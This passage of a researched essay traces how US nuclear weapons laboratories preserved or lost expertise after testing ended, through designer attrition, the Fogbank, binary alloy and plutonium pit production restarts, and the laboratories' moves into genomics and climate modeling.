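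The Navy does expect to deploy the W93, a warhead for its submarine missiles that it and NNSA announced in 2020. Los Alamos is designing the nuclear parts. The work is better training than any exercise because it has a real customer and a delivery date, so designers have to settle disputes and live with the results.

None of these programs gives designers what a test did. To avoid explosive testing, NNSA plans to base the W93's nuclear components on designs that the laboratories tested before 1992. The W93's designers will learn a great deal about engineering and working within limits, but they will have no test to reveal whether they have misjudged the nuclear explosion itself.

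### Who is left

Chiles told the Senate that within twenty years the workforce would have little or no experience of nuclear testing. Those twenty years ended in 2019. It is hard to tell from public figures how many designers with test experience still work at the laboratories. The commission found in 1999 that 60 percent or more of designers were aged 50 to 65, and those people would now be between 77 and 92. Someone who joined at 25 in 1992, the last year of testing, would now be 59 and would have seen tests only as a beginner. A designer who had finished a five-year apprenticeship by then would now be at least 60. The laboratories can still consult some of these people in retirement, but most of the designers who teach today's newcomers must have trained largely after testing ended.

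Later audits of the wider workforce had mixed findings. GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2012) notes that in 2005 GAO had found the effort to recruit and keep critical staff generally effective. In 2011, however, GAO found that NNSA lacked comprehensive information on its contractors' workforce, including data on the critical skills that stewardship needed. In 2012 it found that the sites did not share standard definitions for basic measures such as how often candidates accepted job offers. These gaps make it difficult to judge how well the program had preserved its expertise.

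GAO also reported that some skills had little or no backup within the contractor workforce, and that the contractors were struggling in particular to preserve underground testing skills. Los Alamos officials told the auditors that a scientist or engineer with an advanced degree needed five to ten years to become a fully qualified weapons expert. Some recruiting problems were new since 1999. Young candidates disliked working in secure areas where they could not use their own phones or social media, and remote sites offered few jobs for their spouses.

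The number of contractor employees fell from about 52,000 in 1992 to about 34,000 in 2012, then rose to 59,000 today. The recovery came as NNSA took on new warhead work and rebuilt its factories, so it is not evidence that stewardship alone could attract so many people. The totals are also a poor guide to what happened to designers, who have always been a tiny part of the workforce.

### Does keeping designers keep up the demand for weapons?

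Critics of the weapons program argue that if skilled people need real design work to stay skilled, and will join only if they believe the weapons have a long future, then a government that wants to keep them always has a reason to order weapons. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that lasting disarmament means "unmaking" the entire weapons complex, including its institutions and tacit knowledge. On that view, every designer successfully trained makes disarmament easier to reverse.

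The commission's own findings support part of this charge. The staff it surveyed valued challenging work above everything else. The commission urged the President and Congress to keep telling staff that their mission would stay vital far beyond the usual planning period, and to separate that message from any long-term hope of abolishing nuclear weapons. Chiles then drew on the commission's work in urging the Senate not to ratify the test ban treaty. He listed the loss of experienced staff among his reasons and worried that laboratory officials would come under outside pressure to certify weapons without testing.

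In 1993, Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and retired staff members to discuss its future. One of them feared "far too many people who are willing to certify" new or modified weapons on very little data. Someone then suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify new weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no dissent in the record. Under this approach, the country would keep custodians for its existing warheads but stop training designers.

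Custodians, however, need much of what designers know, because replacement parts are never exact copies. In the 1980s, designers decided which differences mattered. Custodians who could not make such decisions with confidence would also create pressure to resume testing. The United States therefore has good reason to keep some design skill as long as it keeps nuclear weapons, and the critics' argument is strongest as an argument about disarmament.

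The record since 1992 also counts against the idea that designers get the weapons they want. Both design laboratories stayed open, but no new type of warhead has entered the stockpile, and Congress stopped the one replacement that NNSA had selected. The W93 is a harder case for the program's defenders. The Navy had its own reasons for wanting it, but officials could choose a new warhead in 2020 partly because the laboratories still had people able to design one.

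## Production skills that were lost and rebuilt

After the Cold War the United States kept its weapons designers but closed several of the production lines they depended on, and has since spent years trying to restart some of them. One line made Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 submarine warhead, and another made binary alloy, which goes into the cases that enclose a weapon's essential components. The largest made plutonium pits.

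### Fogbank

NNSA refuses to discuss what Fogbank is or what it does. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge made it in the 1980s. In the early 1990s, with no further orders expected, the government ended production and dismantled the facility, leaving only a small pilot plant that had made test quantities.

In 2000 NNSA began a program to refurbish the W76 and found that it needed more Fogbank. GAO reported in March 2009 that the agency had kept few records of how the material was made, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. NNSA saw the danger from the start and rated Fogbank among the program's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practice in the pilot plant, and the laboratories would look for a substitute that was easier to make.

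The new plant opened about a year late. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff. NNSA and the contractor argued over which safety rules applied, and the manager of the W76 program had no authority over the construction. NNSA also halted work at the pilot plant in 2003 because it had moved the money to other refurbishments, and did not resume it until 2004.

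NNSA had dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank almost at once. Los Alamos's simulations were not yet good enough to prove that another material would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy wanted the material that had been used in nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, although its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption.

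In March 2007 NNSA discovered that the final batches of Fogbank were faulty. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and plants. It also resumed its search for a substitute. The first refurbished warhead was still delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

NNSA later said that it had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, about two years after the new plant opened. The agency's original plan had allowed the same time for learning, so its estimate was about right, but the plant's late opening had used up half of that time.

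GAO put the overrun at $69 million. Only $22 million of that went to solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for developing the substitute, and $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant and its technicians ready for warheads that had not arrived. Some accounts give $92 million because they count the $23 million twice. The overrun excludes what NNSA had originally planned to spend on the new plant.

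While the Navy waited for refurbished warheads, it had to replace aging parts in its old ones. NNSA announced in February 2009 that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished warhead, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009), the Navy had apparently still not received one in June.

### A feature nobody had recorded

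Missing records and staff explain why the restart was slow, but they don't fully explain why the material came out wrong. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos's weapons journal, reports that the new team ran into failures like some that the original makers had noted, and that the team traced them to a particular feature of the material. The old process had produced this feature unintentionally, and nobody in the 1980s had specified, tested or controlled it, although a later stage of manufacture depended on it. The new process differed in a way that looked harmless but changed the feature, so the product failed.

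A baker who moves to a new kitchen can have the same problem. If the old oven ran hotter than its dial showed, the temperature in the written recipe was always wrong, and nobody noticed until the oven changed.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's reply to its critics, in which NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It blamed the closure of the old facility, the retirement of experienced staff and the ordinary difficulty of starting any complex process. The denial is hard to reconcile with the title of the Los Alamos article, but it is partly right, because the original makers never had the most important piece of knowledge and so could not have lost it.

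Better record-keeping would have helped only so much, because even a complete archive would have preserved a recipe with the same gap. Veterans of the 1980s might have saved time by recognizing the failures, but they could not have named the cause. Continuous production would have worked better. As long as the plant kept making Fogbank in the old way, the product would have stayed good even though nobody knew why, and if something had changed, experienced people would have been there to see the first bad batch. Similarly, a new team testing AI models for dangerous behavior could follow the written procedure exactly and still leave out a step that the original testers did out of habit.

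Los Alamos ended up understanding Fogbank better than its original makers had. The team worked out what the feature had to be, and the plant now controls it deliberately. NNSA calls the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original product".

Both supporters and opponents of new warheads cited the episode. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, supporters of the Reliable Replacement Warhead pointed to such losses to argue that the country could not refurbish its old weapons forever. The group, which criticizes the weapons program, thought the Los Alamos article disproved this because the repair had only required giving the problem some emphasis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blamed the episode on poor planning and management.

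GAO's evidence supports the charge of bad management, since the plant's one-year delay was almost exactly as long as the warhead's. But even under Code Blue, about the highest priority NNSA could give the work, producing good material took roughly another year. Better management would have exposed the problem sooner but would not have solved it.

### Binary alloy

The public record on binary alloy is much thinner. On November 5, 2026, NNSA announced that it had qualified Y-12 to resume production (Department of Energy, *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years*, 2026). For two decades the weapons complex had relied on a limited supply made years earlier. Experts from Livermore and Los Alamos evaluated the manufacturing process and the finished material before NNSA gave its approval. The announcement omits why production stopped, how long the restart took and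 what it cost.

Fogbank and pit production ended with the Cold War, before stockpile stewardship existed. But the twenty-year gap in binary alloy production began in about 2006, when the stewardship program was 13 years old and spending heavily on science.

Relying on old stock can be sensible if there is enough of it, and NNSA has done so elsewhere. When it refurbished the B61 bomb in the 2000s, it found that it could not reuse one critical material under all the required conditions, and its attempt to develop a better one failed at a cost of $11 million. GAO found that the program then recovered by luck, because the military dropped an outdated requirement and the original material became acceptable again. NNSA no longer made that material, but it could take some from other B61s it was dismantling.

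A stock of old material saves money while it lasts, but it also removes the reason to practice making more. Y-12 is now looking for ways to use weapon materials more efficiently so that enough remains for the future.

### Plutonium pits

Rocky Flats made pits from 1952 until it closed in 1989, and no factory replaced it. Its production records were boxed up and nearly forgotten. Los Alamos National Laboratory has since used them as a guide, and one of its staff called the archive "a well-worn path" even where the laboratory does not follow the old techniques exactly. But the laboratory also acknowledges that making pits "still requires skill, experience, and finesse", and that many of its experienced staff are retiring and leaving the work to people who have built few pits.

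Los Alamos restored the skill once. Between 2007 and 2011 it made 31 pits for the W88, another submarine warhead, or about six a year. Production then stopped, and the laboratory did not approve its next pit for the stockpile until 2024. Energy Secretary Wright left out the W88 pits when he said in March 2025 that the country had built one pit in 25 years.

NNSA's current plan, adopted in 2018, is to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River. Congress wrote the total of 80 into law the following year, and NNSA aimed to reach it as close to 2030 as possible. Independent analysts concluded in 2019 that NNSA could not do this on the planned schedules or budgets. In 2022 the commander of the nuclear forces testified that no amount of money would recover the lost time, and in 2023 NNSA's head confirmed that it would not reach 80 by 2030.

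The Office of Senator Warren (2025) collected these warnings in a letter that urged Wright to pause the Savannah River project. The signatories opposed the plan, but most of their figures come from GAO and NNSA. GAO had identified between $33 billion and $43 billion in current and future budget requests for pit production, and NNSA had already spent more than $5 billion. NNSA still had no estimate of the whole program's cost and no complete schedule linking the work at its sites, so managers can't easily see which delay at one site will hold up the others.

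Savannah River accounts for much of the increase. In 2018 NNSA expected the conversion of an unfinished nuclear fuel plant there to cost between $1.8 billion and $4.6 billion. GAO reported in February 2026 that the cost had passed $22 billion and that the work was due to finish in September 2035 (Liang, 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 lists the cost as $25 billion, which the agency calls a "budgetary placeholder". GAO also found the contractor's performance unsatisfactory and NNSA's own employees skeptical of the timeline. NNSA has opened the contract to other bidders, but in August it extended the current one to September 2027 to keep the workforce stable, Liang reports.

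At Los Alamos, problems in buying gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which people handle plutonium, delayed the installation of equipment. The decision to concentrate on the first pit for the W87-1 warhead also delayed it, because the same staff and rooms had to produce that pit and build the capacity to produce many.

NNSA has responded to the delays by raising the target. In a February 2026 memo, its head of weapons programs called for 60 pits a year at Los Alamos by the end of 2028, with the ability to increase to 100. Sixty a year is about ten times the laboratory's pace between 2007 and 2011. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse the agency of cutting safety corners and bypassing financial oversight to go faster.

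NNSA's record is a reason to worry about compressed schedules. The agency described its B61 schedule as "success-oriented" and left no time for failed tests. GAO found that NNSA finished on time only because the government had cut the number of bombs by about two-thirds and changed some of the program's objectives.

### What the rebuilding cost

| | Fogbank | Binary alloy | Plutonium pits |
|---|---|---|---|
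| Production stopped | Early 1990s | About 2006 | 1989 |
| Production resumed | Spring 2008 | Approved November 2026 | 31 pits in 2007–2011, then a first new pit in 2024 |
| Time to rebuild | 8 years from planning, 2 from the plant's opening | Not announced | About 17 years, from the 2018 plan to the completion date of 2035 |
| Cost | $69 million over plan | Not announced | $33 billion to $43 billion in budget requests |
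| Main cause of the loss | Orders ended, the plant closed and staff left | Not announced | The only factory closed and nobody replaced it |

The pit program's budget is roughly 500 times the Fogbank overrun, but most of that difference has little to do with lost skill. The budget covers a whole program, while the overrun is only the excess over a plan. Pits also need secure buildings where people can handle plutonium safely, and Savannah River's building alone may cost $25 billion.

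Large NNSA projects also run late and over budget when the skill was never lost. Y-12 was making uranium parts when GAO reported in 2009, yet the main building of its new uranium plant is about six years late and will cost $7.45 billion, up from an earlier estimate of $4.73 billion. The pit figures are therefore a poor measure of what it costs to relearn a skill. Fogbank is better evidence, because staff needed two years to make the material properly even though a new plant was ready.

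Keeping the Fogbank line open might not have been cheaper than rebuilding it. The line was closed for about 15 years, so the $69 million overrun comes to between $4 million and $5 million for each year of closure. Pantex, a much larger operation, spent $24 million in a single year on standby. If a minimal Fogbank line had cost $10 million a year, letting it lapse would have saved money unless the new plant cost more than about $80 million. The better argument for keeping the line open is that rebuilding it took time. NNSA could tolerate a one-year delay because the old W76 warheads still worked. If inspectors had found a fault in those warheads that only new Fogbank could fix, the Navy would have had to wait for the new plant.

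### Why the science budget did not protect the plants

In 2003, while NNSA was spending billions of dollars on its scientific campaigns, it ran out of funds for a pilot plant with a few machines. The plant's money went to other warheads rather than directly to the campaigns, but NNSA had no budget for keeping people practiced in a process between orders.

The scientific programs paid people to understand how weapons behave. A simulation calculates that behavior from assumed material properties. It can show what standard a part must meet, but technicians learn to meet that standard by making the part many times and finding out which attempts failed. Nobody at Y-12 could learn to make Fogbank from a model of the warhead, however accurate. Subcritical experiments and studies of plutonium aging likewise improve predictions about old pits but give few people practice in making new ones.

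Science did help rebuild lost production skills. Better simulations gave NNSA enough confidence by 2007 to develop the Fogbank substitute it had abandoned in 2000, and laboratory experts judged whether Y-12's new binary alloy was good enough. A country with skilled weapons scientists can probably rebuild a lost process faster than one without them, though none of these cases compares the two directly.

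Scientific programs that needed a steady supply of manufactured objects did keep people making them. The National Ignition Facility uses up a target with every shot, and small defects show in the results, so its target makers get constant orders and frequent correction. The weapons plants lost both the orders and the correction when production stopped. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) described most of the production facilities as old, in some cases 50 years old, and difficult and costly to run to modern safety standards. Keeping production going at a low rate just for practice was expensive in such old buildings.

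The refurbishment programs were supposed to supply the missing orders, but the work came in bursts. The W87 refurbishment, the first of its kind, ran more than $300 million over budget and about two years late. GAO attributed part of the trouble to restarting "an atrophied production complex" and to training technicians. Los Alamos later had a similar gap in pit production when it finished its 31 pits in 2011 with no comparable order to follow, and it did not approve another pit until 13 years later.

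## How the weapons laboratories entered genomics

A laboratory that runs short of weapons work can look for other work to keep its staff busy. The best-known civilian program at the weapons laboratories was in genomics, the study of an organism's complete DNA. Los Alamos and Livermore helped to start the Human Genome Project, the international effort that read almost all of human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Los Alamos had studied the biological effects of radiation since the 1940s. The Energy Department started its genome program while the United States was still testing about 15 weapons a year, so the program did not begin as a way to occupy bomb designers after the Cold War.

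### Why bomb laboratories had biologists

The physicist Arthur Compton started the first biology project connected with nuclear fission in 1942, because experience with X-rays and radium had shown that radiation endangered workers. After the war, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and the HGP*, Congress directed the department's predecessors to study genetic mutations, especially those caused by radiation.

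The greatest fear was that the damage would pass to later generations. H. J. Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that radiation causes mutations, said that if the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki could see a thousand years ahead, they might wish the bomb had killed them. Women who had survived the bombings reported that men rejected them as wives because of this fear, according to *The Gene Wars* (1994) by Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician who followed the genome debate for the congressional Office of Technology Assessment. From 1947 a commission funded by the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons program, followed the survivors' health. After three decades researchers had found no compelling evidence of genetic change in the survivors' children, but their data could not rule out a small effect.

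Livermore got its own biologists in 1963, when the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a central group to study contamination from nuclear explosions. Nine senior scientists and 30 support staff began work in an old naval barracks, according to the laboratory's *The beginning of LLNL's biomedical program*. They kept cattle to trace how radioactive materials enter milk and meat.

Just after the war, the commission spent far more on genetics than any other agency. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, then grew for three decades and overtook it. By the 1980s most molecular biologists thought of NIH as the natural home of genetics, and few remembered the commission's program.

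### Sorting chromosomes

Human DNA consists of about three billion chemical bases, of four types, divided among 24 kinds of chromosome. To study one kind, a researcher must separate it from the rest. The weapons laboratories became unusually good at this, partly because of an earlier limit on nuclear testing.

Mack Fulwyler, an engineer, joined Los Alamos in the early 1960s to study how fallout affects living tissue. According to Bradford's *In Search of FACS*, Fulwyler's project closed after the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and he went to help other scientists. One of them, a pathologist, thought a machine had detected immature red blood cells. Fulwyler thought the pathologist was misusing the machine, and decided to separate out the odd cells and measure them again.

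He borrowed a method from an experimental ink printer at Stanford. His sorter measured each cell, broke the liquid carrying the cells into droplets, and gave chosen droplets an electric charge so that it could pull them aside. Leonard Herzenberg, a Stanford immunologist, asked for the design in 1967 and adapted it to sort cells that glowed with a fluorescent dye. Biologists worldwide now use such machines, called flow cytometers.

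A similar machine can sort chromosomes. Scientists stain them with a dye that sticks to DNA, so a chromosome with more DNA glows more brightly. A detector measures the glow, and the machine steers the droplet carrying the chromosome into the right tube. Livermore first separated chromosomes this way in 1974 and could sort human ones by the end of the decade. Joe Gray, who built sorters there, recalled that he had simply installed the electronics he was using in physics.

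*The National Laboratory Gene Library Project* reports that outside researchers soon asked for more sorted chromosomes than the two laboratories had time to supply. According to Los Alamos Science's *Libraries from Flow-Sorted Chromosomes* (1992), Los Alamos proposed making a complete set of gene libraries in 1983 and asked Livermore to join. A gene library is a collection of DNA fragments from one chromosome, which researchers copy inside bacteria to have enough to share. Each early library took about two million sorted chromosomes and some twenty hours of machine time. The next set had larger fragments and needed ten times as many chromosomes, so Livermore developed a sorter that ran about ten times faster. The libraries put Los Alamos in touch with hundreds of genetics laboratories.

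### A database for sequences

Sequencing means finding the order of the bases in a piece of DNA. Since the chemistry works only on short pieces, researchers read many overlapping fragments and match their ends. If one fragment is GATTAC and another is TACCGA, they may overlap at TAC, which would make the original GATTACCGA. But a three-letter match happens by chance once in 64 tries, so researchers need much longer overlaps. Starting from a single chromosome helps because far fewer fragments could match by accident.

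In 1979 Walter Goad, one of several Los Alamos physicists who had turned to biology and computing, began a library of published genetic sequences. It became GenBank in 1982 (Cinkosky, Fickett and colleagues, *Electronic Data Publishing in GenBank*) and moved to NIH in 1992. GenBank now holds more than 4.7 billion sequences from over half a million species, according to McDonald's Los Alamos history, *The Blueprint of Living Things* (2026).

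### The Alta meeting

In December 1984, nineteen scientists met for five days at Alta, a ski resort in Utah. The Energy Department helped pay for the meeting because it wanted to know whether new DNA methods could detect extra mutations in atomic-bomb survivors or their children. *The Alta Summit, December 1984* (Cook-Deegan, 1989) gives the numbers involved.

A child is born with about 30 new mutations, or one for every 100 million base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. The survivors' average dose should have raised that rate by about 30 percent, or nine more mutations per child. To detect the increase, researchers would have had to examine 45 billion base pairs of DNA from the children and four to five times as much from their parents.

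So much DNA is necessary because the number of mutations varies by chance. In 45 billion base pairs, unexposed children would have about 450 new mutations and exposed children about 585, and chance would typically shift either count by only 20 to 25. In a tenth as much DNA, the counts would be about 45 and 59, and chance could easily explain the difference. In 1986 the world's laboratories sequenced about two million base pairs a year. At that pace, sequencing the children's DNA alone would have taken more than 20,000 years.

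The scientists concluded that they could not do it without an enormous and expensive program. But most of them had never met before, and they left with new ideas for mapping and reading long stretches of DNA. One participant, Michael Gough, was preparing a report for Congress on ways to detect inherited mutations.

### DeLisi's proposal

Charles DeLisi, a specialist in computational biology, took charge of the Energy Department's health and environmental research in the spring of 1985. That October, while reading a draft of the congressional report, he had the idea of sequencing the whole human genome. He and his colleague David Smith spent the weeks before Christmas planning the project. They asked the biologists at Los Alamos for comments and received an enthusiastic five-page memo. Its main author, Mark Bitensky, recalled J. Robert Oppenheimer's line about becoming "the Destroyer of Worlds"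 and hoped the laboratories would become advocates for understanding human life.

Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, had the idea before DeLisi and held a meeting on it in May 1985, but he never found a donor for the $25 million to $40 million he needed to build an institute. DeLisi ran a federal program and could redirect its money. Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project* (1991) traces what DeLisi did next.

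On March 3 and 4, 1986, Los Alamos held a workshop in Santa Fe, where the scientists agreed that sequencing the genome was feasible but did not agree on how to organize the work. In May DeLisi proposed spending $100 million over six years. The first phase would map the chromosomes by putting their fragments in order, and would develop faster sequencing machines and better software. Sequencing would follow if the first phase succeeded. He took about $5 million from his existing budget to start work in fiscal year 1987, and by December 1986 he had a multiyear agreement with the White House budget office.

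The Department of Energy got its outside advice afterward, from a panel of 14 scientists that first discussed costs in February 1987. That April the panel urged the department to lead the project and spend $200 million a year. Only one of the 14 came from a national laboratory, which made the panel look independent. But Mortimer Mendelsohn, the chairman of its parent committee, headed Livermore's biomedical program. He also sat on the panel and helped gather support for the wording on leadership. The letter that came with the department's *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987) is on Livermore letterhead. At least seven members later told Cook-Deegan that they had reservations about giving the department a blank check but had agreed because NIH seemed unlikely to act.

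### Sharing the project with NIH

James Wyngaarden, the director of NIH, first heard of the plan in June 1986. He said it was "like the National Bureau of Standards proposing to build the B-2 bomber." He supported the idea of a genome project but moved cautiously because many scientists with NIH grants feared that it would consume their funding. NIH received its first dedicated genome money, $17.2 million, in December 1987, for a year in which the Energy Department had asked for $12 million.

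Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, the home of Los Alamos and Sandia, introduced a bill to put the Energy Department in charge. After protests from scientists and industry, the Senate passed a compromise by 88 votes to 1. The two agencies then signed an agreement to cooperate, partly to persuade the House not to legislate. They officially launched the joint project in 1990.

The Energy Department concentrated on sequencing technology, computing and ordering DNA fragments. At first it paid little attention to simpler organisms such as yeast or to tracing how genetic markers pass through families, which geneticists considered essential for finding disease genes. Researchers added both to the shared plan, and NIH's early grants included pilot sequencing of several small organisms. By 1991 NIH had $87 million of the project's $135 million budget, according to *DOE's Genome Project Comes of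 Age*, and its program had overshadowed the department's.

Being a weapons laboratory was a handicap in becoming a genome center. Los Alamos was an obvious site because it had GenBank and Domenici's support. Livermore had comparable skills, but in 1987 the department gave center status to Lawrence Berkeley, a nearby civilian laboratory, before Berkeley had an approved proposal. Cook-Deegan explains that the weapons laboratories answered mainly to the department's national security officials, and that their contracts made patents and staff exchanges harder to arrange. He adds that biologists were easier to recruit to Berkeley than to Livermore, which was on a dry plain and known for the hydrogen bomb. Livermore kept mapping chromosome 19 but did not become a center for several years.

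### The Joint Genome Institute

In the early years each laboratory chose its own chromosomes. Livermore studied chromosome 19 because it carries genes for repairing DNA, a subject that interested its radiation researchers. Los Alamos worked on chromosome 16 and part of chromosome 5. Mapping and small-scale sequencing at three separate centers was a slow way to produce hundreds of millions of base pairs, so the department merged them into the Joint Genome Institute, which began operating in January 1997. Its first director, Elbert Branscomb of Livermore, had attended the Alta meeting.

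In 1999 the Joint Genome Institute moved its sequencing to a light industrial park in Walnut Creek, California. It had 160 employees, according to its *Who We Are*, and planned to have more than 200 researchers working around the clock in three shifts. The chromosomes it was sequencing, 5, 16 and 19, contain about 300 million base pairs, a tenth of the genome (Bioprocess Online, 1999). It finished a draft of them in 2000 and put the results in GenBank, free for anyone to use.

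### "Unemployed bomb-makers"

David Botstein, a geneticist who had been at Alta, called the plan "DOE's program for unemployed bomb-makers." At a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in June 1986, he warned that a huge sequencing project would "indenture" young scientists. He compared it to Lewis and Clark mapping the American West a millimeter at a time, and Cook-Deegan reports that the audience broke into applause. The biologist Leroy Hood supported sequencing but said that the laboratories' technology was irrelevant unless they also had people who understood the biology well enough to direct it.

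The department's defenders replied that the work needed large teams from several disciplines, which universities could not easily accommodate. The laboratories had experience with such teams and had already applied engineering to medicine. They also had computers, sorting machines and a decade of work on chromosomes. This was a fairly good reply to Hood on mapping and computing, but a weaker one on medical genetics, where the department's first plans had obvious gaps.

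Botstein's joke was wrong about the people, because in 1986 the weapons program was busy and biologists were doing the genome work, but it was closer to the truth about the motive. Cook-Deegan concluded from memos and personal notes that DeLisi and Smith set out to give the department's laboratories a new mission. Senator Domenici had a similar concern in May 1987, when he asked a meeting on the laboratories' future, "What happens if peace breaks out?" DeLisi's program was already under way by then, so Domenici's concern helped protect it but did not start it.

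The project's success does not settle whether the laboratories were the right place for it. *Notes from a Revolution*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the early skeptics went wrong by assuming that sequencing technology would stand still. The biologist David Baltimore had guessed that the work would take 100 years, but it took about 15, so sequencing was not the hopeless drudgery that critics had complained of. However, NIH and foreign laboratories did most of the sequencing, and the project might have succeeded without the weapons laboratories once it had begun. The department's clearest contribution was to force a decision when NIH was reluctant. Botstein himself joined the National Academies committee that redesigned the project and endorsed it in 1988.

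### Whether any weapons expertise survived through genomics

Nobody seems to have counted the weapons staff who moved into genomics, and the known cases are few. Fulwyler came from fallout research, Goad was a physicist, and Gray brought his electronics from physics. Their careers show that people trained for one kind of laboratory work could be useful in another, but they all moved long before 1992 and for reasons unrelated to preserving weapons skills.

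The Joint Genome Institute's size also makes a large transfer of weapons staff unlikely. Even if all 160 of its employees in 1999 had once worked on weapons, that would be less than half the number of scientists and engineers, at least 400, who left the Los Alamos weapons divisions between 1993 and 1996. Many of the 160 cannot have been weapons staff, since one of the institute's three parent laboratories was Berkeley, which was not a weapons laboratory, and much of the work was routine sequencing.

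Genomics also gave weapons designers little chance to use their skills. A designer who moved to the unclassified computing work could keep writing and checking simulations of physical systems, but one who moved to the genome program would have had to learn a new trade. The department's biology office paid for the genome work, so the program did not support designers between weapons projects either. A civilian program meant to retain AI safety researchers when funding is low would have to use the skills it was supposed to preserve.

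The program did preserve the laboratories' biology, and some of that later served national security. In the 1990s Livermore began using its DNA methods to detect biological weapons. Livermore and Los Alamos deployed a system at the 2002 Winter Olympics that could detect a release in less than a day. That system grew into BioWatch, which now monitors cities across the country. Los Alamos had started a database of HIV sequences in 1986, and its staff adapted the tools they had built for HIV and found in 2020 that the COVID-19 virus was evolving to become more infectious.

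The gene libraries also helped with the original problem of radiation. Researchers used them to color a single chromosome, which let them see where radiation had made it swap pieces with another and estimate a dose received decades earlier (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory). The method measures damage to survivors' own cells, not damage passed to their children, so it did not answer the question that had brought the scientists to Alta.

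The largest parts of the genome work have since left the weapons laboratories. GenBank has been at NIH since 1992, and Berkeley Lab announced a new building on its campus for the Joint Genome Institute in *Three Questions For JGI Director Nigel Mouncey* (2019). Los Alamos and Livermore still do genomics, much of it on dangerous microbes.

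## How the weapons laboratories entered climate modeling

Climate modeling uses much more of a weapons designer's training than genomics does. Weapons design and climate modeling both depend on large simulations, and people in both fields have to decide how far to trust results for conditions nobody has observed. Livermore has compared the world's climate models since 1989, and Los Alamos wrote a sea-ice model that climate centers in several countries adopted. Since 2025 the administration has wanted to end federal climate research, so the recent budgets for this work are a good test of whether a civilian program can survive a change of political priorities.

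### The same equations

Weapons codes and climate models both start from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. For each cell of a grid, the computer adds what flows in from neighboring cells and subtracts what flows out. It also tracks radiation, which in a warhead means X-rays and in the atmosphere means sunlight and infrared. According to *Entangled histories* (Edwards, 2012), the earliest global climate models relied on numerical methods very similar to those weapons designers had developed to study shock waves. The overlap goes back to ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, whose first big job, in the winter of 1945, was a hydrogen-bomb calculation for Los Alamos. John von Neumann, the mathematician who had suggested that calculation, led the project that produced the first computer weather forecasts on the same machine in 1950.

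A climate simulation may cover a century, far longer than an explosion lasts. In a simple scheme, each time step must be too short for a wave to cross a cell. Fast waves in the atmosphere travel at about 300 meters a second and cross a 100-kilometer cell in 333 seconds, so simulating a century takes about 9.5 million steps. Using 10-kilometer cells would require a hundred times as many cells and steps a tenth as long, or a thousand times as much computation.

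Modelers have found ways to take longer steps, but they still can't calculate everything, so they represent clouds smaller than a cell with approximate formulas. They adjust the numbers in those formulas to match observations, much as weapons designers adjusted their "knobs". Unlike weapons designers, climate modelers can check their codes against new weather every day.

### From fallout to carbon dioxide

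Nuclear testing gave the laboratories a reason to study the atmosphere, because they needed to know where the wind would carry fallout. According to Edwards, the networks that followed the radioactive plume from the Fukushima reactors in 2011 grew out of systems and computer models for tracking fallout. The tests also released radioactive carbon, which scientists followed through the air, the oceans and living things to learn how carbon dioxide moves between them.

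Around 1960 Cecil Leith, a Livermore physicist who had worked on weapons calculations, wrote one of the first computer models of the whole atmosphere. In the 1970s Livermore built a service to forecast where an accidental release of radioactive material would drift, and officials used it during the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979.

The Department of Energy, founded in 1977, soon began a research program on carbon dioxide, since most of the country's energy came from fossil fuels. Livermore already had people who could do the work, and two of its scientists, Michael MacCracken and Frederick Luther, edited one of the program's main assessments in 1985. In the same decade, researchers also used climate models to estimate how much the smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet. Edwards argues that without these models, political leaders would not have understood how much of life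 on Earth nuclear weapons could destroy.

### How a model comparison works

By the 1980s several groups had global climate models, but their results differed surprisingly widely, even for cloud cover, rainfall and air temperatures in the present climate. Potter, Bader and colleagues report in *Celebrating Two Decades of the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison* that modelers were often fiercely protective of their results, and that they made early comparisons by exchanging maps and diagrams.

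Robert Cess, an atmospheric scientist at Stony Brook, led the first organized comparison in 1984. He wanted to know why some models warmed much more than others under the same forcing. Simulating the oceans' slow response would have taken too much computer time, so his team had each modeling group set the sea surface 2°C colder and then 2°C warmer, and calculate how much more energy the warmer planet lost to space.

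Suppose the Earth in one climate model sends an extra 2 watts per square meter to space for each degree of warming, and the Earth in another sends only 1 watt. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 watts per square meter, so the first must warm by 2 degrees to restore the balance and the second by 4. Cess's team found a similar spread among models and traced most of it to clouds, because the models gave similar results for clear skies. With a single model, the team wrote in 1990, "we could not so confidently conclude that cloud feedback is a key issue".

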